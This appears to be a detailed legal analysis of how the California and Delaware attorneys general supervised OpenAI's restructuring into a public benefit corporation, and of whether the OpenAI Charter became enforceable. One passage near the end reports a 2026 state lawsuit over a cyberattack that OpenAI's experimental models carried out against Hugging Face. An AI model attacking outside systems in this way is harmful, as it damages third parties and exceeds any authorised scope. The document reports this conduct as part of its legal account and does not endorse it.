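Six days after the twelve former employees filed their brief in Musk's case, five of them signed an open letter to Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware. An attorney general can hold a charity to its purpose without having given it money, worked for it or signed a contract with it. Both offices were already examining OpenAI's plans, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to Bonta's office since January 2024.

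### Whom each office represents

The beneficiaries of a private trust can sue a trustee who cheats them. The people a charity serves are too numerous and too loosely defined to do that, so the state does it for them. American attorneys general inherited this role, known as *parens patriae*, from the English crown. The law professor Evelyn Brody notes that the people who create, fund and run a charity choose whom it serves, not the state. An attorney general can therefore hold OpenAI to the purpose it adopted but cannot substitute one she thinks wiser.

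In Delaware the duty comes from court decisions. The leading one is the Supreme Court of Delaware's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), in which the attorney general and three members of the Kirby family sued the directors of the family's foundation. Much of the work is more routine. For example, an April 2026 opinion (Delaware Courts, 2026) concerns a case in which the attorney general disputed the date on which a small foundation's sole director took office.

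OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI addressed the Charter to the same group. That group cannot sue, but Delaware's attorney general can sue on its behalf.

California's Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act sets out the attorney general's powers over charities. Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, making charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting charitable assets. Section 12588 lets the attorney general investigate whether a charity is carrying out its purposes, make people testify under oath, and demand documents. Section 12591 lets the attorney general go to court to secure compliance.

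OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so it is unclear how far California's powers over it reach. *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which a group of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders sent to Bonta on 9 April, makes the fullest argument that they cover OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI built up its charitable assets in California, worked mainly there and had almost no contact with Delaware. It cites *Lidow v. Superior Court* (2012), in which a California appeal court applied California law to a Delaware company. That case concerned a chief executive who said his company had forced him out for raising concerns about its conduct, so it supports the argument about charities only by analogy. OpenAI's lawyers chose not to contest the point while negotiating with Bonta's office, and no court has ruled on it for OpenAI.

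### What they can enforce, and the Charter's place in it

Both attorneys general can enforce the purpose in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, the duties its directors owe to that purpose, and the rule that charitable assets must serve it. In *Oberly*, the Delaware court said that an action posing a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the corporation's legal power, even if directors with no personal interest in the action approve it.

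These rules can stop a charity from spending its money on something worthwhile. Queen of Angels Hospital, a California nonprofit, leased out its hospital in the 1970s and planned to spend the rent on clinics. The attorney general objected, and in 1977 an appeals court held that the charity had to keep running a hospital because its articles of incorporation committed it to that, even if the clinics were a good idea.

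An attorney general cannot enforce the Charter the way she can enforce the purpose in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's directors can run the nonprofit in many ways without breaching their duties, and the Charter describes the way they chose in 2018. If OpenAI licensed a powerful model exclusively to one customer, for example, an attorney general could not win simply by quoting the Charter's promise to use OpenAI's influence for the benefit of all. She would have to show that the directors had acted disloyally or carelessly, or that the deal threatened the purpose in the certificate.

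The Charter could still help her show that, because the certificate does not define AGI or explain what it means for AGI to benefit all of humanity. The directors amended the certificate in 2020 with a sentence they had already published in the Charter, so the Charter is the natural place to look for its meaning. The Charter also says "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This adds little to the law, since the directors already owe a duty to a purpose whose beneficiaries are all of humanity, but it would make it hard for them to say they had not understood whom they were serving or had thought investors came first.

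This kind of evidence can help either side. OpenAI can cite the Charter's statement that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to argue that raising large sums from investors serves the purpose. A Delaware judge might not consider the Charter if she found the certificate's words clear.

Someone could argue that the Charter counts for more in California because Section 12588 refers to purposes stated in the articles of incorporation "or other instrument". That phrase more naturally covers a trust deed or a will, which creates the obligation. The section also concerns what the attorney general may investigate, so even if the Charter counted as an instrument, its promises would not become enforceable duties.

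### How the reviews began

Public Citizen first wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, seven weeks after OpenAI's board removed and then reinstated Altman. In its second letter, Public Citizen (2024) argued that the for-profit company now controlled the nonprofit. It also argued that if the nonprofit no longer served its charitable purpose, California law required the state to dissolve it and give the value of its assets to other charities. Public Citizen sent both letters before OpenAI announced any restructuring. They concerned the board's conduct, so later promises about structure could not fully answer them.

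Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, after press reports that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit. She wrote to OpenAI's lawyers that her office should see the terms of any deal before it closed, so that charitable assets "are not transferred to private interests without due consideration", according to Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024). Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied publicly that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive "full value" for its stake, but he did not say who would control the technology.

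On 6 December, Christopher Lamerdin, a California deputy attorney general, wrote to OpenAI and quoted the clause in the nonprofit's certificate that makes its assets "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 8 January, its restructuring plan, the value of its assets and an account of any transfers, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025). The attorney general's office called this an ongoing investigation and would not say whether OpenAI had replied. On 12 December, Meta also urged Bonta to stop the conversion. Meta competes with OpenAI, so its letter was self-interested, but it made a serious argument that startups might copy OpenAI and keep the tax advantages of a charity until they were ready to make money.

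OpenAI's plan, published on 27 December 2024, was for a new PBC to "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would own shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work "in sectors such as health care, education, and science". This resembled what Queen of Angels had tried to do. The nonprofit's certificate commits it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and a foundation could do a lot of good by paying for clinics and schools without fulfilling that commitment.

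### The two offices and Musk's lawsuit

Musk had asked the federal court to stop the restructuring, partly because the attorneys general had not approved it. On 30 December Jennings disclosed in an amicus brief that her office was investigating, as Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. The judge accepted the brief and one from Encode, an AI policy group, but later refused the former employees' brief at a different stage of the case. Musk welcomed Delaware's investigation but told the judge that it came too late and could not protect his interests, according to Mealey's *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (2025).

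After Musk named California Attorney General Bonta in his amended complaint, Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case. He relied on the Eleventh Amendment, which generally protects states from suits in federal court, and also said that Musk had stated no claim against him (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit* (2025) later described both attorneys general as having filed court papers challenging OpenAI's plan, but Bonta's motion sought his own dismissal.

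Musk and Zilis then applied for relator status, which would have let them sue OpenAI in the name of the people of California. A relator needs the attorney general's permission, and Bonta's office refused it in April 2025. Caitlin Noble, the supervising deputy, wrote that the request did not serve the public interest and that Musk appeared to want "the charitable assets for his own use". Musk had joined a bid for OpenAI's assets two months earlier. Noble also explained that a relator normally has no personal stake in the outcome, according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI on behalf* (2025). In June she declined to reconsider and wrote that the law gave Musk no right to request reconsideration, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

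OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) gave the federal judge the refusal the day after OpenAI received it. The quoted reasons, however, concern Musk's motives, and the state continued its own review of OpenAI. In April 2026, Musk asked the court to send any gains to the nonprofit, which removed the problem Noble had identified. By then it suited OpenAI to emphasise how closely the states supervised it, because it could argue that Musk's proposed orders would displace two attorneys general who had spent more than a year on the restructuring.

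### The petition: what OpenAI had already done

Most people who wrote to the attorneys general in 2025 wanted them to stop the December plan. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* went further and said that OpenAI had been breaking the law for years.

The petitioners conceded that the 2019 restructuring, which moved the nonprofit's staff and technology into a for-profit, was technically acceptable because the nonprofit's board kept control. But they argued that Altman's return in November 2023 showed that the board lacked real control, because people with a financial interest in the company had overridden it. They said a board unable to carry out its own decision could not protect charitable assets.

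They also attacked the April 2020 amendment, which removed the open source language from the certificate. They argued that California trust law barred OpenAI from using assets it had received under the old purpose to pursue the new one. An attorney general could make this argument about everything the nonprofit owned in April 2020, while Musk could make a similar one only about his own gifts, and only if he proved that he had attached conditions to them. The hedging in the original open source language weakens the petitioners' argument, and they acknowledged that there are reasons to worry about open source AI.

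This argument would not help anyone trying to enforce the Charter, because the amendment that the petitioners called illegal is the one that put the Charter's opening sentence into the certificate.

The petitioners modeled their remedy on the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers and hospitals became businesses and regulators made them fund independent foundations. Blue Cross of California gave two foundations more than $3 billion in stock. The petitioners wanted Bonta to halt the restructuring, value OpenAI's charitable assets in full and move them to nonprofits with no ties to OpenAI. Public Citizen wanted much the same. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, estimated in October 2024 that a for-profit OpenAI should pay at least $30 billion for control. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* later urged them to reject a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit.

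An independent foundation would have been free of the conflicts of interest that troubled the petitioners, but it would not have controlled an AI company. OpenAI's promises to avoid a race and assist a careful rival would have remained online, but no charity would have controlled the business they were meant to restrain.

### The Not for Private Gain letter

The April letter sought the opposite remedy. It asked the attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and said that no price could make up for losing that control. It gave the hypothetical example of "a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring nuclear technology is developed safely" selling its control over the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

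The *Not for Private Gain* letter is dated 17 April 2025. Its signatories included ten people who had worked at OpenAI, among them Page Hedley, and representatives of Encode and of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, all Nobel laureates, also signed, as did law professors such as Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard and Michael Dorff of UCLA, who has written a book on public benefit corporations.

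They based their case on the certificate and used the Charter to explain it. They argued that OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI go well, and that building AGI is only one way to do that. They cited the Charter's statement that OpenAI will consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve the same outcome, and a 2019 interview in which Brockman said that the true mission "isn't for OpenAI to build AGI". If that reading is right, OpenAI cannot justify a restructuring merely by showing that it would help OpenAI beat its competitors.

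The signatories used the stop-and-assist clause to support the same argument, because it describes a situation in which racing to build AGI would defeat the mission. They also used it to answer an argument they expected from OpenAI, that an American company must reach AGI before a Chinese one. If so, they wrote, OpenAI could give its computing power, staff and technology to another American company or to the government.

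They also quoted Altman's 2018 explanation of why OpenAI had published the Charter: "We made this public so the public would hold us accountable to that." This is good evidence that OpenAI meant the Charter seriously but weaker evidence of a legal duty, since a company can invite public criticism without agreeing that anyone may sue.

The signatories listed six safeguards that they said the restructuring put at risk. In a follow-up letter of 12 May, four of them and Vivian Dong, also of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, revised the list to reflect OpenAI's new plan. The table shows their assessment of each version.

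| Safeguard | Structure before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Plan of 5 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe the purpose a duty that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| Independent directors form a majority | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
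| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Stop-and-assist clause | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

The first two requests mattered most to them because the others only work if someone can enforce them. Bonta and Jennings supervise charities, and under the December plan a charity would no longer have controlled the business. Only shareholders could then have sued the PBC's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and shareholders usually want more profit.

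The signatories had strong evidence about the PBC form from OpenAI itself. When asked in 2019 why OpenAI had not become a PBC, Brockman answered that it needed to write its own rules, such as "Fiduciary duty to the charter" and full control by the nonprofit.

They asked the attorneys general to put thirteen questions to OpenAI, including whether the PBC would recommit to the Charter and whether OpenAI considered any other leading AI company to be aligned with its mission. The second question matters because the stop-and-assist clause would have little effect if OpenAI thinks no rival could ever qualify. They also asked that the mission take priority over profit and over winning the race, and that any director who had undermined the board's decision on the restructuring be removed. They said the board should have its own staff and budget, and that an independent body might need to oversee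 the changes.

The signatories based their argument about control on a 2002 Pennsylvania case, in which the attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling stake in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court accepted that even a price above market value might not compensate the trust. Delaware and California don't have to follow that decision, but the attorney general intervened even though the trust would have been paid very well, which is close to what the signatories wanted in OpenAI's case.

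The hardest question for them was why the safeguards were worth saving when the conduct they complained about had happened under the nonprofit's control. They accused OpenAI of rushing safety tests and breaking a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. They answered that a charity's directors have an enforceable duty, which the attorneys general should enforce. That is sound in principle, though by April 2025 neither office had taken OpenAI to court over any of those complaints.

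### The plan of 5 May and what it left out

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. Jennings's office says this followed "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with them when explaining the decision. The outside letters arrived in the same weeks, so nobody outside the talks can tell how much the letters and the talks each contributed. Jennings had made nonprofit control one of the aims of her review, along with the primacy of the safety mission and fair treatment of the nonprofit.

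In the follow-up letter, *Not for Private Gain* welcomed the change but argued that "control" could mean much less than before. The nonprofit had managed the old company directly, and the company's operating agreement put the mission and the Charter ahead of profit. As a shareholder of a PBC, the nonprofit would normally have little power beyond electing directors.

Those directors would also have different duties, because a PBC's directors must weigh shareholders' interests as well as the mission. If they released a profitable product that the nonprofit thought harmful to the mission, the nonprofit could replace them, but the new directors would have the same legal duty and might reach the same decision. The attorneys general could do no more, because they have authority over the business only through the nonprofit's board and within that board's powers.

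The authors then made the most direct proposal so far for making the Charter binding. They asked the attorneys general to require the PBC's certificate of incorporation to state that its officers and directors owe their primary fiduciary duty to the mission and the Charter, ahead of every other interest. Delaware law lets a company include a wide range of provisions about its directors' powers in its certificate. The authors also wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit or some other enforcement body, because the duty would have little effect if only shareholders could enforce it.

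This would have turned a page that OpenAI can edit at will into a term that it could change only through a formal amendment. It would also have created problems, because OpenAI did not write the Charter as a set of legal duties. Directors would have had to work out how a forecast about publishing less research could bind them, and investors might have refused to buy shares in a company with such a term. Limiting the clause to a few of the Charter's commitments would have avoided most of these problems.

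### OpenAI's reply

On 15 May two of OpenAI's lawyers, Ann O'Leary and William Savitt, answered the April petition in a thirteen-page letter to Bonta. They first pointed out that the petitioners were attacking a plan OpenAI had dropped. Under the new plan, they wrote, the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors", could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to any change in the mission or any sale of the company. This partly answered the follow-up letter, which had cited reports that the power to remove directors was still undecided.

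They also denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. They said the nonprofit had exchanged its technology in 2019 for a stake in the for-profit, at a value set by an independent appraisal, and still held that stake. Employees' shares served the mission, they argued, because OpenAI needed to attract talented people. They said the 1990s health cases did not apply because OpenAI was not converting a nonprofit and because regulators in those cases had relied on statutes written for health facilities. They considered Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, a better comparison, since a nonprofit foundation owns the company that earns the money. On the nonprofit's tax exemption, they quoted Noble, who had left such questions to the Internal Revenue Service in a letter to Musk.

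OpenAI's lawyers cited the Charter where it helped them, for its definition of AGI and for the same passages about the mission and about being on the cutting edge that OpenAI had quoted against Musk. Because OpenAI has treated the Charter as an authority on what its purpose means, it can less easily object when critics do the same with other passages.

They were less careful with the operating agreement. To show that investors had always known the terms, they quoted its notice that OpenAI's duty to the mission takes precedence over profit. In the original, the duty is to the mission "and the principles advanced in the OpenAI, Inc. Charter", but they replaced those words with an ellipsis. Lawyers often shorten quotations, and the sentence still supports their point about profit. But the cut removed the Charter from the only clause that gave it priority over investors, and the official receiving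 the letter was deciding what the new company should have to promise. The letter did not say whether the PBC would adopt the Charter.

OpenAI had the stronger argument about money. The petitioners had not shown that anyone had taken the nonprofit's stake, and their plan to move its assets elsewhere depended on a loss of control that was no longer going to happen. But as *Queen of Angels* shows, fair value does not settle whether a charity is keeping to its purpose, and on that question the critics had the stronger argument. O'Leary and Savitt wrote that the PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit, but acknowledged that its directors would have to balance that mission against shareholders' interests, whereas the old agreement put the mission first.

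### From May to October

The attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating over that gap. Jennings hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the investment bank Moelis to support Owen Lefkon, her director of fraud and consumer protection, in the talks. Her spokesman told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the state does not often intervene this way, and that such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals.

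Neither office sued OpenAI over the restructuring, but the possibility of a lawsuit gave both a strong bargaining position. Axios reported that investors who had funded OpenAI on condition that it change its structure could ask for their money back if it had not done so within two years. A lawsuit by either state could have delayed the deal past that deadline even if OpenAI eventually won. This kind of pressure works best before a deal closes, because afterwards an attorney general who is unhappy with OpenAI has to persuade a judge.

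Bonta signed his agreement with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. A judge who found that the restructuring violated the certificate could have blocked it, but would have had no obvious basis for ordering OpenAI to keep the Charter. The attorneys general were able to make keeping the Charter a condition of staying out of court.

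## The conditions of October 2025 and the Charter's place in them

Bonta set out his conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with the nonprofit, and Jennings set out hers in the Delaware statement. Not For Private Gain counted twenty concessions, most of which appear in both documents. One concerns the Charter, and the value of that concession depends on its wording and on who made the promise.

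### Publishing the Charter and using it

In paragraph 4 of the California memorandum, the nonprofit agreed that the PBC "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". OpenAI could argue that it promised only to publish the Charter, and that the rest of the sentence explains what the document is. On that reading, it would keep its promise by leaving the Charter on its website, where it had been for seven years.

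Jennings's office, the Delaware Department of Justice, described a stronger commitment. It announced that the PBC's mission would be identical to the nonprofit's, and that this would include "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter. If the PBC has to use the principles, it would break that commitment by keeping the Charter posted but ignoring it.

The announcement is a press release, however, and the condition itself is in paragraph 3 of the Delaware statement. Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the Delaware and California documents and treated that paragraph and California's paragraph 4 as one commitment, which it summarised as the PBC publishing the Charter. The two paragraphs are probably worded very similarly, since Delaware's paragraph on safety decisions, which the group has quoted, matches California's almost word for word.

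Not For Private Gain has also interpreted the commitment in two ways. In November 2025 it wrote that the attorneys general had required the PBC to "adopt" the Charter, but ten months later it marked OpenAI as compliant because the Charter was still on the website.

If the question came to court, the state's best argument would be that nobody needs to bargain for the publication of a page that is already public, so the words "will use" must have added something. Delaware's announcement is evidence of what they added. OpenAI could answer that a promise to keep the page up has some value, and that the parties used firmer language when they wanted a duty. In paragraph 5, for example, the nonprofit's directors "shall" act to further the mission.

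The state has the stronger argument, but winning it would not help much in most cases. A duty to "use" principles is loose, and many of the Charter's principles are aims or forecasts. A judge could find a breach if the PBC publicly renounced the Charter, but it would be much harder to show that one product launch or licensing deal breached paragraph 4.

A remark from Jennings's office seems to support the stronger reading. A lawyer there told the Financial Times that the "charter" had been important to the office and was "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain, which quoted the remark, took "charter" to mean the 2018 Charter. The lawyer may instead have meant the PBC's certificate of incorporation, which contains the clause on safety decisions that the group considered the most important concession. The California memorandum uses "PBC Delaware charter" to mean the certificate.

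### The conditions around the Charter

Paragraph 4 has little effect without the surrounding conditions, which determine what the nonprofit and the states can do if the PBC departs from its principles.

| Condition | California paragraph | Delaware paragraph | What it adds to the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them | 2 | 1 | The nonprofit can replace directors who ignore the Charter |
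| The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | 3 | 2 | The PBC's stated purpose is the one the Charter explains |
| The PBC publishes the Charter | 4 | 3 | OpenAI cannot quietly take it down |
| On safety and security, the PBC's directors consider only the mission | 8 | 6 | Investors' interests cannot outweigh the mission there |
| The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt releases | 11 | 9 | People outside the PBC's management can act on a safety concern |
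| The PBC reports publicly on the mission every year | 17 | 15 | The public can compare its conduct with its principles |
| OpenAI's leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | 18 | 16 | Officials can ask about the Charter without going to court |

The condition on safety and security helps the Charter most. Paragraph 8 requires the PBC's certificate to make directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, instead of balancing interests as usual. On those issues, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The paragraph relies on section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which allows a certificate to change how a board uses its powers.

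If the PBC's board had to decide whether to release a profitable model before its safety tests were complete, the directors would not be allowed to consider the revenue. They would need some idea of what the mission requires, and the nonprofit has agreed with California that the Charter describes the principles for carrying out the mission. A director who wanted to wait could cite the Charter's commitment to do the research required to make AGI safe.

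On matters other than safety and security, the directors go back to balancing competing interests. Not For Private Gain regretted, for example, that the condition does not expressly cover lobbying. Several of the Charter's promises probably get only this weaker protection, including those about conflicts of interest and, in many cases, about uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". When deciding whether to license a model exclusively to one rich customer, the PBC's board could weigh the Charter against the price.

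The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the PBC's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee can require the PBC to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Under paragraph 9, the PBC and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

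The nonprofit also holds the PBC's Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. While the nonprofit holds these shares, the PBC needs its written approval to change the mission, sell the company or amend its corporate governance guidelines, among other things. If the PBC's board abandoned the Charter, an attorney general could ask the nonprofit's directors why they had not replaced that board, though they would still have a good deal of discretion in how they answered.

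Delaware does not require a PBC to tell the public how it is serving its public benefit, so the annual report goes beyond what the law requires. But OpenAI has to use the report to "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", which it could do without discussing the Charter. The meetings with California's attorney general may be more useful, because the parties set the agenda beforehand and the state can put the Charter on it. Members of the nonprofit's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet twice a year, and senior people from the PBC every quarter.

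### The memorandum as a contract

Unlike the Charter, the California memorandum has most of what a court looks for in a contract. Each side gave something, since the nonprofit accepted the conditions and Bonta agreed in paragraph 22 not to object to the recapitalization. Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed for the state. Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at OpenAI OpCo, LLC, an operating company, signed "on behalf of OpenAI, Inc.", which is the nonprofit.

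The PBC did not sign, and on 27 October it did not yet exist. Delaware approved its certificate at 8:07 the next morning, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. The parties used "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", but named only the nonprofit and the attorney general as "Parties". Under paragraph 23, the terms apply only to the parties.

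In the memorandum, the nonprofit promises that the PBC will publish the Charter, which is a promise about what another company will do. Such promises are common. If a parent company promises a customer that its subsidiary will deliver machinery, and the machinery never arrives, the customer can sue the parent. If the Charter disappeared from the website, California could sue the nonprofit and ask a judge to order it to use its powers over the PBC. The state could also argue that the PBC took on the promises by accepting the benefit of the deal. Courts sometimes hold a company to a contract it did not sign for that reason, but nobody has tested the argument against the PBC.

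Under paragraph 24 of the memorandum, disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and both sides accepted its jurisdiction. The nonprofit also signed a preamble stating that California supervises out-of-state charities with assets in California, "such as the NFP" (the nonprofit). A few months earlier, it was unclear how far California's powers over a Delaware charity extended. OpenAI would now have trouble contesting those powers, at least in a dispute about the memorandum.

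The memorandum has no expiry date. Under paragraph 27 it ends only if both sides agree in writing, so OpenAI can't cancel it alone, even after a change of leadership or a stock market listing. But OpenAI and a future attorney general could agree to end it without anyone else's consent. Musk, a former employee or a competitor could not sue for a breach because they aren't parties to it.

OpenAI might try to narrow paragraph 4 by pointing to the heading above the conditions, "Representations". In contract law, a representation is usually a statement that has to be true when it is made, while a promise is about what someone will do later. OpenAI could argue that its statement about the Charter was true in October 2025 and that it owes nothing more. The defence would be weak, because the line directly below the heading is "It is therefore agreed", and nearly all the conditions are about the future.

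The parties also agreed in paragraph 25 that they had no other understandings on the subject. That would make it difficult for California to rely on any private assurance during the negotiations that the PBC would follow every part of the Charter. A judge could still look at the negotiations to work out what "will use" meant.

The memorandum lists no penalties. A judge could order the nonprofit to comply, but damages would make little sense because the state would not have lost money. Bonta agreed not to object in reliance on OpenAI's information being accurate, so if it was not, California could also claim that OpenAI had misled it, and he could then object. Unwinding the recapitalization would be drastic by that stage, because investors have put in billions of dollars in reliance on it.

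Jennings's document instead states that she would not object on certain conditions. According to *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* in Obsolete, a newsletter that followed the restructuring closely, both attorneys general made their decisions depend on the conditions and kept the right to go to court.

Neither attorney general gave OpenAI a general release. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported a complaint by Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff that the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct with a hasty deal. California's memorandum did not do that. Under paragraph 23, it does not decide either party's rights in any other lawsuit, and in paragraph 28 the attorney general "expressly reserves all rights and waives none".

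California has since used those rights. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sued both the nonprofit and the PBC in San Francisco over a July 2026 cyberattack by OpenAI's experimental models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state sued under its unfair competition and nuisance laws, which apply to the PBC directly, so it does not need the nonprofit's promises or the Charter.

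### Rewriting the Charter without notice

Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the PBC, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. A change to the Charter is not on this list or among the actions that need the nonprofit's approval. The state can charge the nonprofit for expert advice only on matters that require notice.

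OpenAI could therefore delete a sentence from the Charter without telling Bonta first. Whether that would break paragraph 4 depends on the words "as published at", which come just before the Charter's web address. They could mean the text on that page when the parties signed, or whatever text is there at any given time.

In the memorandum, the parties tied the nonprofit's mission to its certificate "as currently codified" and the safety committee's powers to a board resolution of 15 September 2024. They evidently knew how to fix a text to a date but did not do so for the Charter, which helps OpenAI. On the other hand, a promise to publish a page that OpenAI could empty the next day would be worthless, and courts prefer a reading that gives a clause some effect. A contract that refers to another document also normally means the document as it stood at signing, unless the parties provide for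 later changes. If OpenAI deleted something important, the state would probably win, but it would be suing after the deletion.

Adding a notice requirement to the items in paragraph 19 would have made a lawsuit less likely to be necessary, because the state could have objected to the new text while it was still a draft.

OpenAI came close to testing this gap on 26 April 2026, when it published Altman's five new principles. Altman introduced them as "the principles that guide our work", directly after stating the mission. Six months earlier, the nonprofit had told California that the Charter described the principles the PBC would use. Altman did not explain how the two sets of principles relate.

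*OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) compared the Charter with OpenAI's new principles and concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safer competitor. That went too far, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the Charter, and Not For Private Gain found it still on the website in September with the stop-and-assist clause intact. Desmarais was right that the new document does not contain a promise to step aside. The closest statement is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

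OpenAI did not have to notify California before publishing the new principles, and publishing them did not break the promise to publish the Charter. The state could argue that the PBC had stopped using the Charter, particularly since OpenAI described the five principles as its guide again in June. But a company can have two sets of principles, and these do not contradict each other on their face. For example, both include resisting the concentration of power. The state would have a clearer case if the PBC made a decision that the Charter forbids and the new principles allow.

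Altman promised that OpenAI would be "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change". The promise is useful, but he made it to the public on a website, just as OpenAI published the Charter in 2018.

### The PBC's certificate and its governance guidelines

Obsolete obtained and published the PBC's 30-page certificate of incorporation. Article III contains the mission and the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety and security issues. Article IV contains the nonprofit's approval rights, and Article V includes the procedure for removing directors.

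According to Not For Private Gain's November 2025 statement, the certificate does not contain the stop-and-assist commitment. Nobody has pointed to any reference to the Charter in it either. OpenAI had not amended the certificate as of September 2026.

The Charter could also appear in the PBC's corporate governance guidelines, which boards use to record how they work, including how they choose directors and run committees. Paragraph 16 of the memorandum requires OpenAI to have these guidelines, but OpenAI is not known to have published them, and nobody has reported that they mention the Charter. The PBC cannot amend them without the nonprofit's written approval, so if a Charter commitment were written into them, the nonprofit's board would have to vote on any change to it.

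Not For Private Gain argued that the stop-and-assist commitment would have to be in the certificate "to legally bind the PBC". This is right about the duties of the PBC's directors, which come from Delaware law and the certificate. A director who ignored the Charter while attending to the mission would not have broken either, and the nonprofit's signature on the memorandum doesn't change that. The old operating agreement had put the Charter ahead of profit, but the attorneys general's conditions moved the mission into the new company's certificate and left the Charter in a side agreement.

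The PBC could also have bound itself to the Charter's commitments by contract. Two of the conditions depend on contracts between the PBC and the nonprofit, one on the safety committee's approval right and one on the staff and technology the PBC must provide. Under a similar contract covering the Charter, the nonprofit could have sued the PBC for a breach, and if it did not, the attorneys general could have asked why. But almost the same people would have been on both sides of the contract, and they could have changed it without telling the public, whereas an amendment to a certificate has to be filed with Delaware.

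Putting the Charter in the certificate would also not have settled who would enforce it. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of a PBC sue over its directors' duty to balance profit and public benefit. The nonprofit is one of them, but most of the others invested to make money. The attorneys general would still have had to work through the nonprofit, as they do now.

Not For Private Gain still saw value in paragraph 4, because the Charter is a guide to what the mission means. In a March 2025 submission to the U.S. government, OpenAI had described its mission in terms of building AI to help people solve hard problems, a description that would suit almost any AI company. The Charter makes it harder to describe the mission that way, since OpenAI can also fulfil it by helping others. The group thought the attorneys general should judge OpenAI's compliance in light of the Charter's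 principles. This is the most realistic use for paragraph 4, because an official who asks whether the PBC's directors considered "only the Mission" now has a text, acknowledged by the nonprofit, that explains what the mission involves.

### Criticism of the terms

Most of the criticism was about whether the nonprofit would use its powers. When the recapitalization closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. Hedley said this greatly weakened the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the PBC's directors, since the nonprofit's directors would mostly be hiring and firing themselves. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation said there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here".

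OpenAI says the overlap keeps the mission and commercial success advancing together and avoids "fragmented governance". That is sensible for day-to-day business, because two hostile boards could paralyse a company. It is a poor answer on oversight, because the purpose of a separate board is to be able to disagree. Markov, one of the former employees who had tried to support Musk's case, offered a better defence, saying that the outcome was better than he had expected and that the nonprofit's directors still owe the mission a duty that the attorneys general can enforce.

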